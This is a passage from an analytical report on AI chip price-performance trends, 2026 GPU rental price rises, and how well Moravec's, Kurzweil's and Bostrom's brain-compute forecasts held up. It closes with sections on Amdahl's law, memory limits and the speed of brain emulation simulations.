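Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on November 5, still gives 49%. But the underlying data stop at the end of 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete, so the figure doesn't reflect 2026 prices.

### How the method changes the answer

For the newest chips, the estimate depends most on which number precision is used. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip's score doesn't rise if it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. This works well unless a manufacturer speeds up only one format. The GB300 improves on the GB200 only for 4-bit numbers, and its score is based on its 4-bit speed. If the score used its 8-bit speed instead, the GB300 would be worse value than the GB200, because it costs more. The same fit to the quarterly data would then give growth of about 40%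 a year instead of 49%.

All these figures use peak speeds. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how fast racks of Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open language model, and checks its method against 111 benchmark runs of that model's predecessor. The chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory-reading speed. The memory figure matters more when a language model writes its answer, because the model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time and has to read its parameters from memory again for each token, while much of the arithmetic hardware is idle.

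The shortfall affects the growth rate too, because memory has recently improved faster than arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold up to mid-2026 with all those sold up to mid-2025. Their combined peak speed at 8 bits grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second figure comes from an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has a context of about 262,000 tokens already stored in memory. One GB300 equals eight H200s on this index, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

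By 8-bit peak speed, a GB300 is worth only about two and a half H100s or H200s. Epoch AI's price estimates for 2025 make it about 1.65 times as expensive as either one, so performance per dollar rose 1.5-fold by peak speed and almost fivefold by the index. The larger figure is partly theoretical, since the GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicts in a test with a newer model, Kimi K3. It also applies to only one kind of work. Peak speed is the better guide for a program that keeps the arithmetic units busy.

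It also matters whether a study follows the best chips or typical ones. In the 2022 sample, performance per dollar doubled every 2.95 years among the fastest chips and every 2.07 years among those that machine-learning researchers typically used. The second group contained only 26 chips, and the interval for its doubling time runs from about 1.5 to 3.1 years, so the difference could be chance. A real difference is plausible, though, because the newest and fastest chip usually sells at a premium. The chart from Our World in Data includes only GPUs that developers have used to train major AI models, so it doesn't show the trend for home computers.

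The seller's margin can distort comparisons between manufacturers. NVIDIA sells its chips to other companies, and Epoch AI counts what they pay. Google had been building TPUs mainly for its own data centers, so Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners. By these figures, the TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300. The two would be equal if the GB300 were counted at NVIDIA's cost of supplying it and that cost were 40% of the selling price. In a discussion under *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a reader cited NVIDIA's accounts for the year to January 2024, which show costs of $17 billion on revenue of $61 billion, or 28%. If the GB300 has a similar margin, it costs less per operation to make than the TPU, and Google's apparent lead comes from comparing NVIDIA's selling price with Google's cost.

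Changes in profit margins can also distort a trend. If competition forced NVIDIA to sell at cost, price-performance would jump about 3.6-fold without any technical progress. That equals a little over three years of improvement at the current rate, but it could happen only once. Losing the margin might also slow later progress, since that money pays for designing the next chip.

Adjusting for inflation makes less difference. It raises Epoch AI's growth rate from 45% to 49%. A 2023 price is higher when converted to 2025 dollars, so the fall in price since then is larger.

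None of these figures measures the cost of using AI. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with a language model falls by a factor of five to ten each year. On a logarithmic scale, hardware that improves 1.49-fold a year explains at most a quarter of that decline. Inferring the hardware trend from the falling prices of AI services would therefore give a rate several times too fast.

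### When the price goes up

Price-performance can fall even when chips don't get worse. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). A dollar therefore rented 28% less computation in March than in October. If rents had followed Epoch AI's trend for chip purchases, a dollar would have rented 18% more.

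Most of the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in rents to memory prices and demand. Contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server manufacturers raised prices by more than the memory had cost them, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned purchases, which kept new capacity off the market. Demand was growing because people were generating more images and video and, above all, running AI agents on long tasks. AI companies also renewed their contracts for old H100s, so few became available to other customers.

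SemiAnalysis bases its index on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which it checks against actual transactions. It arranges some of those transactions itself, so it is well informed but has an interest in the market. The index's focus on contracts is an advantage because cloud companies tend to keep their advertised hourly prices fixed for months, even as machines sell out, and then change them abruptly.

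Rents kept rising through 2026, though the sources disagree about how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that by late October, rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, citing Ornn Data figures published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reported figures from Silicon Data, another price tracker, that show B200 rents rising from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August. Both sets of figures can be right only if B200 rents nearly doubled in the autumn or the two firms track different kinds of deal.

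The second explanation probably accounts for some of it. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A forecaster who used advertised prices instead of transaction prices could get a figure almost 30% higher.

Rental price increases can cancel the gain in performance per dollar from a new generation of chips, at least for some work. On October 1, Nebius raised its hourly price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 and for a B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, from $7.85 to $9.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At 8 bits, a B300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. A customer who rented an H100 in September and switched to a B300 in October would have paid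 about two and a half times as much per hour, and so would have got no more 8-bit computation per dollar. The switch would still have improved price-performance for work that can use 4-bit numbers or benefits from the B300's faster memory.

The shortage may last. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a given model grows 3.4-fold. Epoch calls the comparison highly uncertain because it doesn't know how large the models behind the demand are. The three big memory manufacturers had already sold their output of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use, through 2027. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports that the head of one of them, SK hynix, expects 2027 to be the worst year. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon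 wafer as ordinary server memory of the same capacity, so making more of it reduces the supply of ordinary memory.

A jump in rental prices changes a long-range forecast fairly little. If price-performance improves tenfold every 5.8 years, a 38% increase, or 0.14 factors of ten, delays a date by about ten months. Even the H200's 160% increase delays it by only about two and a half years. A larger error can come from the growth rate. Someone who fits a trend to a few years of prices that happen to start in a glut or end in a shortage will underestimate the growth rate, and the error will build up over a forecast of several decades. Epoch AI's 49% growth rate has a related weakness because it leaves out servers, where the first price increases of 2026 appeared.

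### Exponential, or faster?

Defenders of Kurzweil's double exponential expect price-performance to improve much faster over the next few years than a steady rate would imply. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* calculated in 2023 that computing would become about 10 times cheaper by 2030 under a plain exponential, and closer to 1,000 times cheaper under the accelerating curve.

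The second number is rough even by the essay's own standards. Its curve, fitted by eye to Kurzweil's chart, gives a current doubling time of 0.93 years. If that stayed constant, price-performance would improve by a factor of about 185 in seven years. When a reader asked how the curve could yield 1,000, the author replied that the historical trend fluctuates too much for precision, but that a factor below 100 would surprise him.

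He argues mainly from the historical record, writing that anyone who had made ten-year forecasts with a simple exponential, at any time in the past century, would have been too pessimistic. That is true of someone who extrapolated the slow growth of the 1970s into the 1990s, but not of someone who extrapolated the 1990s into the 2010s, when growth was slower by most measurements. Growth rates rose from under 30% to 80%, fell to somewhere between 15% and 33%, and then rose to 49%, which looks more like irregular waves than steady acceleration.

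Critics replied that physics will stop the curve. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. One critic estimated that reliable hardware would need over 100 kT per bit, which at room temperature is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Current hardware is still far from that limit. A GB300 is rated at 1,400 watts and 15 petaFLOP/s, so each 4-bit operation takes about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, more than 200,000 times as much. The true margin is smaller because an operation erases many bits, but the energy limit alone is unlikely to determine what happens by 2030, and transistor size is the more pressing problem.

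The essay's author also replied that his critics were thinking of chip speed, while the curve shows speed divided by price. Larger factories and better manufacturing could make chips much cheaper without making them faster, and another reader added that NVIDIA's margins leave plenty of room for price cuts. Both points are fair, but prices can also rise, and heavy investment in AI since he wrote has so far made existing chips more expensive to rent.

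The years since 2023 allow a first test. With a doubling time of 0.93 years, price-performance would have grown nearly eightfold between early 2023 and late 2025. A plain exponential that reaches a factor of 10 in seven years predicts 2.5-fold growth over the same period, which matches Epoch AI's measurement. Even at the price Google pays its suppliers, the TPU v6e has only 6.4 times the price-performance of the average chip of early 2023. Unless a new technology closes the gap, forecasters have better reason to assume a steady growth rate, with a range at least as wide as 36% to 66% a year.

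## Did the predicted dates come true?

The fastest supercomputers reached the forecasters' estimates of the brain's processing speed either on time or up to three years late. The forecasts of when $1,000 would buy that speed had mixed results. Graphics chips roughly reached Moravec's estimate at that price in 2023, within the decade he had named. Kurzweil's estimate was higher, and he expected $1,000 to buy it in 2023, but at the end of 2025 that sum still bought only about a hundredth of that speed.

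Two of the forecasts in the table come from later articles, Bostrom's *When Machines Outsmart Humans* and Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008). Moravec predicted that home computers would take another 20 or 30 years to match the brain.

| Forecaster | Measure | Threshold (operations per second) | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (1998) | Fastest supercomputer | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | June 2005 |
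| Kurzweil (2001) | Fastest supercomputer | 2 × 10¹⁶ | By 2010 | June 2013 |
| Bostrom (1998) | Fastest supercomputer | 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | June 2018 |
| Bostrom (later essay) | Fastest supercomputer | 10¹⁷ | Before 2019 | June 2018 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Fastest supercomputer | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | June 2022 |
| Moravec (1988) | $10 million | 10¹³ | Before 2010 | 2004, for about $6 million |
| Moravec (1988) | $1,000 | 10¹³ | By 2030 | By 2017, on the best-value hardware |
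| Moravec (1998) | $1,000 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | About 2023, on graphics chips |
| Moravec (2008) | Home computer | 10¹⁴ | 2028–2038 | About 2023, on graphics chips |
| Kurzweil (2001) | $1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 | About 100 times short at the end of 2025 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | $1 million of commodity hardware | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | About 6 times short at the end of 2025 |

### When the largest machines got there

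TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed on a single 64-bit test, so its lists give consistent dates. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the first half of 2005. It ran at 136.8 teraFLOP/s on TOP500's *June 2005* list, after doubling in size in six months. The 2005 date is near the early end of Bostrom's range and about three years before Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed.

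Supercomputers reached Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second three years later than he predicted. China's Tianhe-2 passed it in June 2013 with 33.86 petaFLOP/s, according to TOP500's *June 2013*. The delay goes back to IBM's plans for Blue Gene. Kurzweil expected a Blue Gene machine to reach 10¹⁵ operations per second by 2005, but no machine on the TOP500 list reached that speed until Roadrunner in 2008.

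Summit passed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in June 2018, at 122.3 petaFLOP/s (TOP500's *June 2018*). Since December 1997, the speed of the fastest machine had doubled about every 15 months, halfway between the 12 and 18 months that Bostrom had assumed. The trend also held for at least six years past 2012, which was as far ahead as he was confident it would continue.

Bostrom's later essay gets the same crossing right partly by luck. It assumes that speed doubles every two years and concludes that the fastest machine will reach 10¹⁷ before 2019. That date follows if he started from the 10¹⁵ that IBM was planning for 2005. BlueGene/L had only about a seventh of that speed in June 2005, but over the next 13 years the top speed doubled every 16 months rather than every two years, so the two errors cancelled out.

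The roadmap predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2019. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached 1.102 exaFLOP/s in June 2022, and TOP500's *June 2022* calls it the first true exascale machine. The 11-year forecast was therefore off by three years, and the gap has since grown. Frontier was about six times slower than the roadmap's trend implied for 2022. LineShine took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaFLOP/s, when the trend implied 34 times that speed. The trend had put LineShine's speed in late 2020.

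These dates shift by a year or more if the rules change:

- **Peak speed.** Sequoia and Titan passed 2 × 10¹⁶ on paper by the end of 2012, and China's Sunway TaihuLight passed 10¹⁷ in 2016, two years before Summit did so on the test.
- **Lower precision.** Frontier reached 6.86 exaFLOP/s on a mixed-precision test, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022). At the roadmap's growth rate, that sixfold difference is worth about three years, as much as the forecast missed by.
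- **Unlisted machines.** By many accounts China already had two exascale systems in May 2022, one of them for more than a year, but it had not submitted either to the ranking, as insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) points out.

The ranking has also become a poor guide to the largest machines available for AI. Only 27 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). Experts told The Express Tribune (2026) that LineShine's first place may reflect China's wish for self-sufficiency in computing more than its standing in AI. The largest known AI data center, at about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, is about 15 times ahead of the roadmap's trend, but its chips cost tens of billions of dollars, while the trend assumed a machine costing about $100 million.

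### What $1,000 buys: Moravec's threshold

Moravec's early price forecasts were too cautious. Virginia Tech reached 10¹³ operations per second in 2004, well before his predicted date of 2010, by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Moravec called this a record low cost.

His 1998 threshold was ten times higher, at 10¹⁴ instructions per second for $1,000. The RX 7600 graphics card of 2023 gives about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000 at 32 bits. That is 80% of the threshold if one floating-point operation counts as one instruction. Grace instead used a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to older computers:

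millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

The conversion formula turns Moravec's 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which the card easily exceeds. The best-value hardware that AI Impacts found in 2017 had already reached that threshold. But the formula extrapolates far beyond the machines it is based on, so an error of a factor of three either way wouldn't be surprising.

The average AI chip got there a little later. Dividing Epoch AI's bit-operations by eight gives the equivalent number of 8-bit operations, and by that count buyers' average passed 10¹⁴ per $1,000 in early 2025. (Nobody can buy a fortieth of a $43,000 chip, of course. For a household, the graphics card is the better test.)

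A graphics card is arguably not the kind of computer Moravec had in mind, because his MIPS figures came from benchmarks of ordinary processors, which can run almost any program well. He told Hanson in 1998 that he had tried half a dozen ways to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, when the workstation on his desk already delivered 20. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who commented on the same paper, questioned whether the cheap machine had to be a general-purpose computer. He suggested adding reprogrammable chips to a desktop computer, which he thought might already provide Deep Blue's power for less than $6,000. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helps, and named graphics chips as an example, but thought the advantage might be fleeting. The advantage has lasted for neural networks, because most of their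 computation consists of multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel.

Moravec's prediction of a $1,000 brain has come only partly true by his own criteria. If the $1,000 has to cover a whole computer, it buys one with a single RX 7600, which performs about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and falls short of the threshold by either conversion. Memory also falls far short, since even $1,000 worth of these cards has only about 30 gigabytes, less than a 3,000th of the 100 terabytes that Moravec allowed for a brain.

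### What $1,000 buys: Kurzweil's threshold

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. For $1,000, that comes to

1.4 × 10¹⁵ / 8 bits = 1.8 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second

Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ is about 114 times as much. If price-performance keeps growing 49% a year, the gap will close in 12 years, and the $1,000 brain will arrive around the end of 2037 instead of in 2023. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's range, 36% to 66% a year, it will arrive between 2035 and 2041.

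His formula looks worse than his threshold. It implies that $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁷ calculations per second by the end of 2025, around 600 times the actual figure.

The shortfall of 114 depends on several choices about units. Dividing by eight gives the GB300 a speed of 7.5 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, but its rated speed is 5. Using the rated speed raises the shortfall to about 140 and makes the date half a year later. At 32 bits, the same division would overstate the chip's speed more than twentyfold. The shortfall also depends on what Kurzweil means by "calculation". A neural network multiplies each signal by the strength of a connection and adds up the results, and a chip's rating counts the multiplication and the addition separately. If Kurzweil counts the two together as one calculation, the shortfall doubles and the date is almost two years later.

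Some assumptions bring the date closer to Kurzweil's prediction. Google's TPU v6e offered about two and a half times the average performance per dollar, and using it would bring the date forward to about 2035. Using the lower estimate of the brain's processing speed in his 2005 book, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, would bring it forward by almost two years. Only his 2024 estimate of 10¹⁴ makes the hardware arrive on schedule, and he adopted it after the original date had passed.

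The roadmap's forecast for commodity hardware erred in the opposite direction. Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2042. At the end of 2025 it bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per second, which would grow to 10¹⁸ around 2030 at 49% a year. If an emulation needs more precise arithmetic, $1 million would buy enough computing speed only later. Still, their trend was based on ordinary processors and didn't account for how much cheaper graphics chips would make this kind of calculation.

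### Moravec's longer estimate

By 2008 Moravec had become less optimistic about home computers. In the Scientific American article, he estimated that a $1,099 MacBook ran at about 10,000 MIPS, roughly matching a guppy's brain. Matching a human brain would take 10,000 times that speed, or a little over 13 doublings. His forecasts of 20 and 30 years imply a doubling every 18 and 27 months, respectively.

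The longer figure fits the growth of the previous decade. Home computers had gone from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 10,000 in 2008, doubling every 28 months. At that pace, an ordinary laptop would match his brain estimate around 2039. Graphics chips reached that level much earlier, but he was roughly right to expect slower progress from ordinary processors.

Grace instead thought Moravec had lengthened his forecast because cost reductions had "abated" since 1990, and she found no evidence of such a slowdown. In context, though, he seems to mean that robot builders had stopped moving to cheaper and smaller machines. Since 1990 they had used falling costs to get more speed.

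The best-known date in Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* is for robot intelligence rather than hardware. The subtitle, which is the same in the 1999 and 2008 versions, predicts that robots will start to rival human intelligence by 2050. In the 2008 text, Moravec more specifically expects a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He was therefore allowing up to a decade or so between adequate hardware and a finished robot.

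### Fast machines without human-level AI

In October 2005 Bostrom added a postscript to his paper saying that BlueGene/L had exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power. He also noted that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough in recent years. He repeated this in 2008, and gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

This is evidence against the simplest view of hardware, in which the brain uses easy algorithms and AI follows almost as soon as someone has a fast enough machine. It isn't strong evidence, because hardly anyone was able to try building AI on such a machine. BlueGene/L belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Moravec had expected the first machines this fast to belong to such laboratories, so the lack of a result in 2005 doesn't count against his forecast.

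The brain estimate could also have been too low. Bostrom's 2005 postscript mentions Blue Brain, a project to simulate a small column of brain tissue in great detail. Scaling that simulation up to a whole brain would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200 times his own upper estimate. LineShine is nine times too slow for that. If the higher figure is right, no supercomputer on the list is fast enough yet. But people could go on claiming this indefinitely if they raised the estimate each time a supercomputer reached it.

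Similarly, Frontier reached the roadmap's 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a spiking model of the brain, but no human emulation followed. The roadmap's dates were only for hardware and were nearly right, but that hardware turned out not to be enough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* now puts the requirement at 10 to 40 times the roadmap's figure, or about 1 to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 16 bits, and reports that experts expect human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest.

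### Do the 2020s vindicate Moravec?

Very capable AI arrived in the 2020s, as Moravec had predicted in 1998. By 2026, AI systems could prove difficult theorems and do software work that takes a skilled person a day. Moravec was also right, contrary to McCarthy's view, that AI had lacked enough computing power.

The arrival of capable AI in the decade Moravec predicted doesn't confirm his $1,000 threshold. Kurzweil predicted the same decade using a brain estimate 200 times higher, so the timing would confirm his threshold equally well, yet hardware at the price he specified is still about a hundredfold short of it. Bostrom's forecast, based on raw speed, also fits. He allowed up to ten years after the first supercomputer of a given speed for AI researchers to get a machine that fast, which for his upper estimate means between 2025 and 2034. They had one by 2023, when about 100 H100 chips,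 costing $3 million, could perform 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16 bits. Because the three thresholds pointed to roughly the same period, we can't tell from the date alone which one mattered.

How developers built these systems is more informative, and Moravec's account fits it badly. Even the factory computer he imagined for training robots would have cost only about $1 million, while Colossus cost about $7 billion. On hardware progress alone, a developer with $1 million would have to wait about 22 years after Colossus, until 2047, to buy a machine as fast. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec acknowledged that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase its researchers' computing power, but he expected this to speed up the work only "somewhat".

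The order in which abilities arrived is a problem for him too. In 2008 he expected robots to retrace the evolution of animal brains:

| Computing power | Comparable animal | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 MIPS | Lizard | Almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010 |
| 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learning from rewards and failures |
| 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
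| 100 million MIPS | Human | Abstract reasoning |

No robot on sale in 2010 could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Programs that reason about mathematics came before robots that can reliably do general housework, the reverse of the order he expected.

Moravec suggested a test of his own theory. If computing power isn't enough, he wrote, people will someday find skills that robots still lack even with as much computing power as a whole brain. By his estimate of the brain's computing power, housework is now such a skill. Robots have enough operations per second for it, but they may lack training data or good enough hands rather than some unknown principle of intelligence.

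His emphasis on price holds up better than his threshold. At Roadrunner's price in 2008, about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have cost $7 billion. By 2025, 73 H100 chips could provide that speed at 16-bit precision for about $2 million. Between Roadrunner and Colossus, the budget for a leading machine grew about fiftyfold after inflation, while computing power per dollar grew several thousandfold, partly because AI needs less precise arithmetic. Falling prices did more than rising budgets to make the AI of the 2020s possible, but companies spending billions benefited long before a household could afford the same machines.

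## What can more money not speed up, and what does that mean for brain emulation?

Spending billions on hardware speeds up work that many processors can share, but does much less for work in which each step needs the result of the one before. Brain emulation involves both kinds of work. Billions of neurons act at the same time, so a bigger computer can simulate more of them. But what a brain does in one moment depends on the moment before, so a bigger computer may not make an emulated brain think any faster.

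### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours. Any number of processors can split 95 hours of that work, but the other five hours consist of steps that must run one after another.

| Processors | Hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 |

Going from 100 processors to 1,000 costs ten times as much and saves 51 minutes, and no budget can bring the job below five hours. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967. As a formula, Amdahl's law is

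speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

where s is the fraction of the work that has to run in sequence and n is the number of processors. However large n gets, the speedup stays below 1/s, which is 20 in this example.

The law leaves out the time processors spend exchanging results, which can make a bigger machine slower. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a patch of cortex (the brain's outer layer) with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The simulation ran 22.7 times faster than living tissue on four Graphcore chips, a record for this circuit, but at most 15.6 times faster on eight. Calculating each neuron's state was already the smallest part of the job, so dividing that work further saved little time, and the signals had to reach twice as many chips.

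### Why processors stopped getting faster clocks

Until the mid-2000s, each generation of processors had a faster clock, so anyone who wanted more serial speed could wait for it. Clock speeds have since stalled. Sandberg and Bostrom list a brain simulation from 2005 that ran on processors with 3 billion cycles a second, while NVIDIA's GB200, released two decades later, runs at about 2 billion cycles a second.

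The cause is heat. The power that a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), the square of its voltage, and the number of times it switches per second. For decades, each generation made transistors about 30% shorter and narrower, which halved their area. Capacitance and voltage fell by about 30% too, and the smaller transistors could switch about 40% faster. The power of each transistor therefore changed by a factor of

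0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 = 0.48

Power and area both halved, so a square millimeter of chip gave off no more heat than before, even though the chip ran faster. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described this pattern in 1974.

It ended when voltages stopped falling. Below a certain voltage, transistors no longer switch off completely, and they leak current even when idle. With the voltage fixed, the factor becomes

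0.7 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.98

Each transistor now uses as much power as its predecessor in half the space, so heat per square millimeter doubles with every generation. Manufacturers therefore kept clock speeds roughly constant and used the extra transistors to put more processor cores on each chip. Better designs have still raised the number of steps a core completes per cycle, but most of the growth in raw speed and price-performance since then has come from doing more operations at once.

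### Memory has fallen behind

A processor also has to wait for data. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the amount of memory a dollar buys grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while the speed of fetching a single item from it took 18.9 years to improve tenfold. At those rates, the same money would buy about 8,700 times as much memory after 18.9 years, but each fetch would be only ten times faster. A single processor would take about 870 times as long as before to read through all of it one item at a time. The gap was wider for disk drives, where a tenfold improvement took 3.5 years for capacity and 29.3 years for access speed.

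An emulation probably has to update most of its stored data at every time step, so slow memory access slows it down a lot. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this might force projects to use many small processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few powerful ones. The Graphcore chips are built this way, with a small, fast memory beside each core. This is a large part of why Schöfmann and colleagues could set their record.

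Buyers can get more data per second by adding memory chips that work in parallel, but even this rate has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has tripled every two years, while the rate of reading from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate of moving data between chips 1.4-fold. At these rates, over ten years arithmetic becomes about 240 times faster, reading from memory about ten times faster, and moving data between chips about five times faster.

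The roadmap was too optimistic about memory capacity as well. It estimated that an emulation of spiking neurons would need 8,000 terabytes and that $1 million would buy this much in 2019, long before commodity computers could do the arithmetic. El Capitan, a US supercomputer in a class that typically costs about $600 million, has only 5,400 terabytes of fast memory. (Slower memory is much cheaper, so this comparison exaggerates the miss.)

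AI chips also show this imbalance. About 1,000 H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the speed given in the roadmap for a spiking emulation. But each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 100,000 of them to hold the emulation's 8,000 terabytes. A forecaster who counts only operations per second would underestimate the number of chips needed by a factor of 100.

### Measuring the brain by its communication

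If moving data is the bottleneck, operations per second may be the wrong unit for comparing brains and computers. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit used by a supercomputer ranking called Graph 500. In the Graph 500 test, a computer builds a large random network of nodes joined by links, or edges. It then picks 64 starting nodes and follows the links outward from each one. Its score is the number of links it follows per second.

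A brain can't take this test, but it is already a network, with neurons as nodes and synapses as links. AI Impacts counted one traversed link each time a nerve signal, or spike, crosses a synapse:

1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, then held the record with 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS. The brain's estimated performance therefore ranged from slightly below Sequoia's to about 28 times Sequoia's. A billion TEPS cost around $0.26 an hour in 2015, which gives the earlier price of $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

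AI Impacts guessed that this price would fall tenfold every four years and reach $100 an hour, its threshold for wage parity, between about 2022 and 2028. Grace (2015) noted in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* that these dates were later than those implied by Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates, though all the dates were fairly close together.

The method's great advantage is that spikes are easier to count than operations, because nobody knows how many operations a neuron performs. It still requires several assumptions:

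- **Communication inside neurons doesn't count.** If it matters, the true figure is higher.
- **Following a link is equivalent to passing on a spike.** A spike's exact timing may carry extra information, though one of the researchers at AI Impacts expected this to change the result less than twofold.
- **Synapses are active as often as the average neuron fires.** This would be wrong if the busiest neurons had unusually many or few synapses.
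- **The shape of the network makes little difference.** Graph 500 networks have about 32 links per node, while a neuron has several thousand. On the other hand, many of the brain's connections are probably local, which should make them easier for a computer to handle than random ones.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the firing rate. Its range covers a factor of 20, while the range for the number of synapses covers less than a factor of two.

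TEPS is still a measure of total capacity, so a buyer can raise it by adding processors, but it is a poor measure of how often those processors have to wait for one another. At its record speed, Sequoia could search a network with 35 trillion links in about a second and a half. Every part of such a network can be reached through a few links, so the search takes only a handful of rounds of coordination. A simulated brain that advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond needs 10,000 rounds for every second of brain time. A machine could therefore match the brain's TEPS and still run an emulation slowly. AI Impacts describes the brain's TEPS figure as a lower bound on the communication that a simulation needs.

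### How slowly do brain simulations run?

Neuroscientists describe a simulation's speed by its slowdown, the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain time. In the early 1950s, calculating a single nerve impulse took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator. An impulse lasts about a millisecond, so the slowdown was nearly 30 million.

One simulation in the roadmap shows how size trades off against speed. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, about as many as in a human brain, on a cluster of 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The cluster couldn't store so many synapses, so the program regenerated each connection whenever it needed it. This makes the method unsuitable for emulation, which has to reproduce the connections of a particular brain.

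A year later, Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses on an IBM Blue Gene. They stored the synapses and divided each neuron into six electrical compartments. Simulating one second of activity took 5,942 seconds, or about an hour and 40 minutes.

The most detailed large brain simulation of 2025 modeled the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo (UEC, 2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told the news site GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that simulating one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds.

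| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-sized network, 2005 | 100 billion | 10¹⁵, not stored | 27 processors | 4.2 million |
| Cortex model, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | Blue Gene | 5,942 |
| Visual areas of a macaque's cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | About 15 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | Up to 32 |
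| Patch of cortex, 2026 | 77,000 | 300 million | 4 Graphcore chips | 0.044 |

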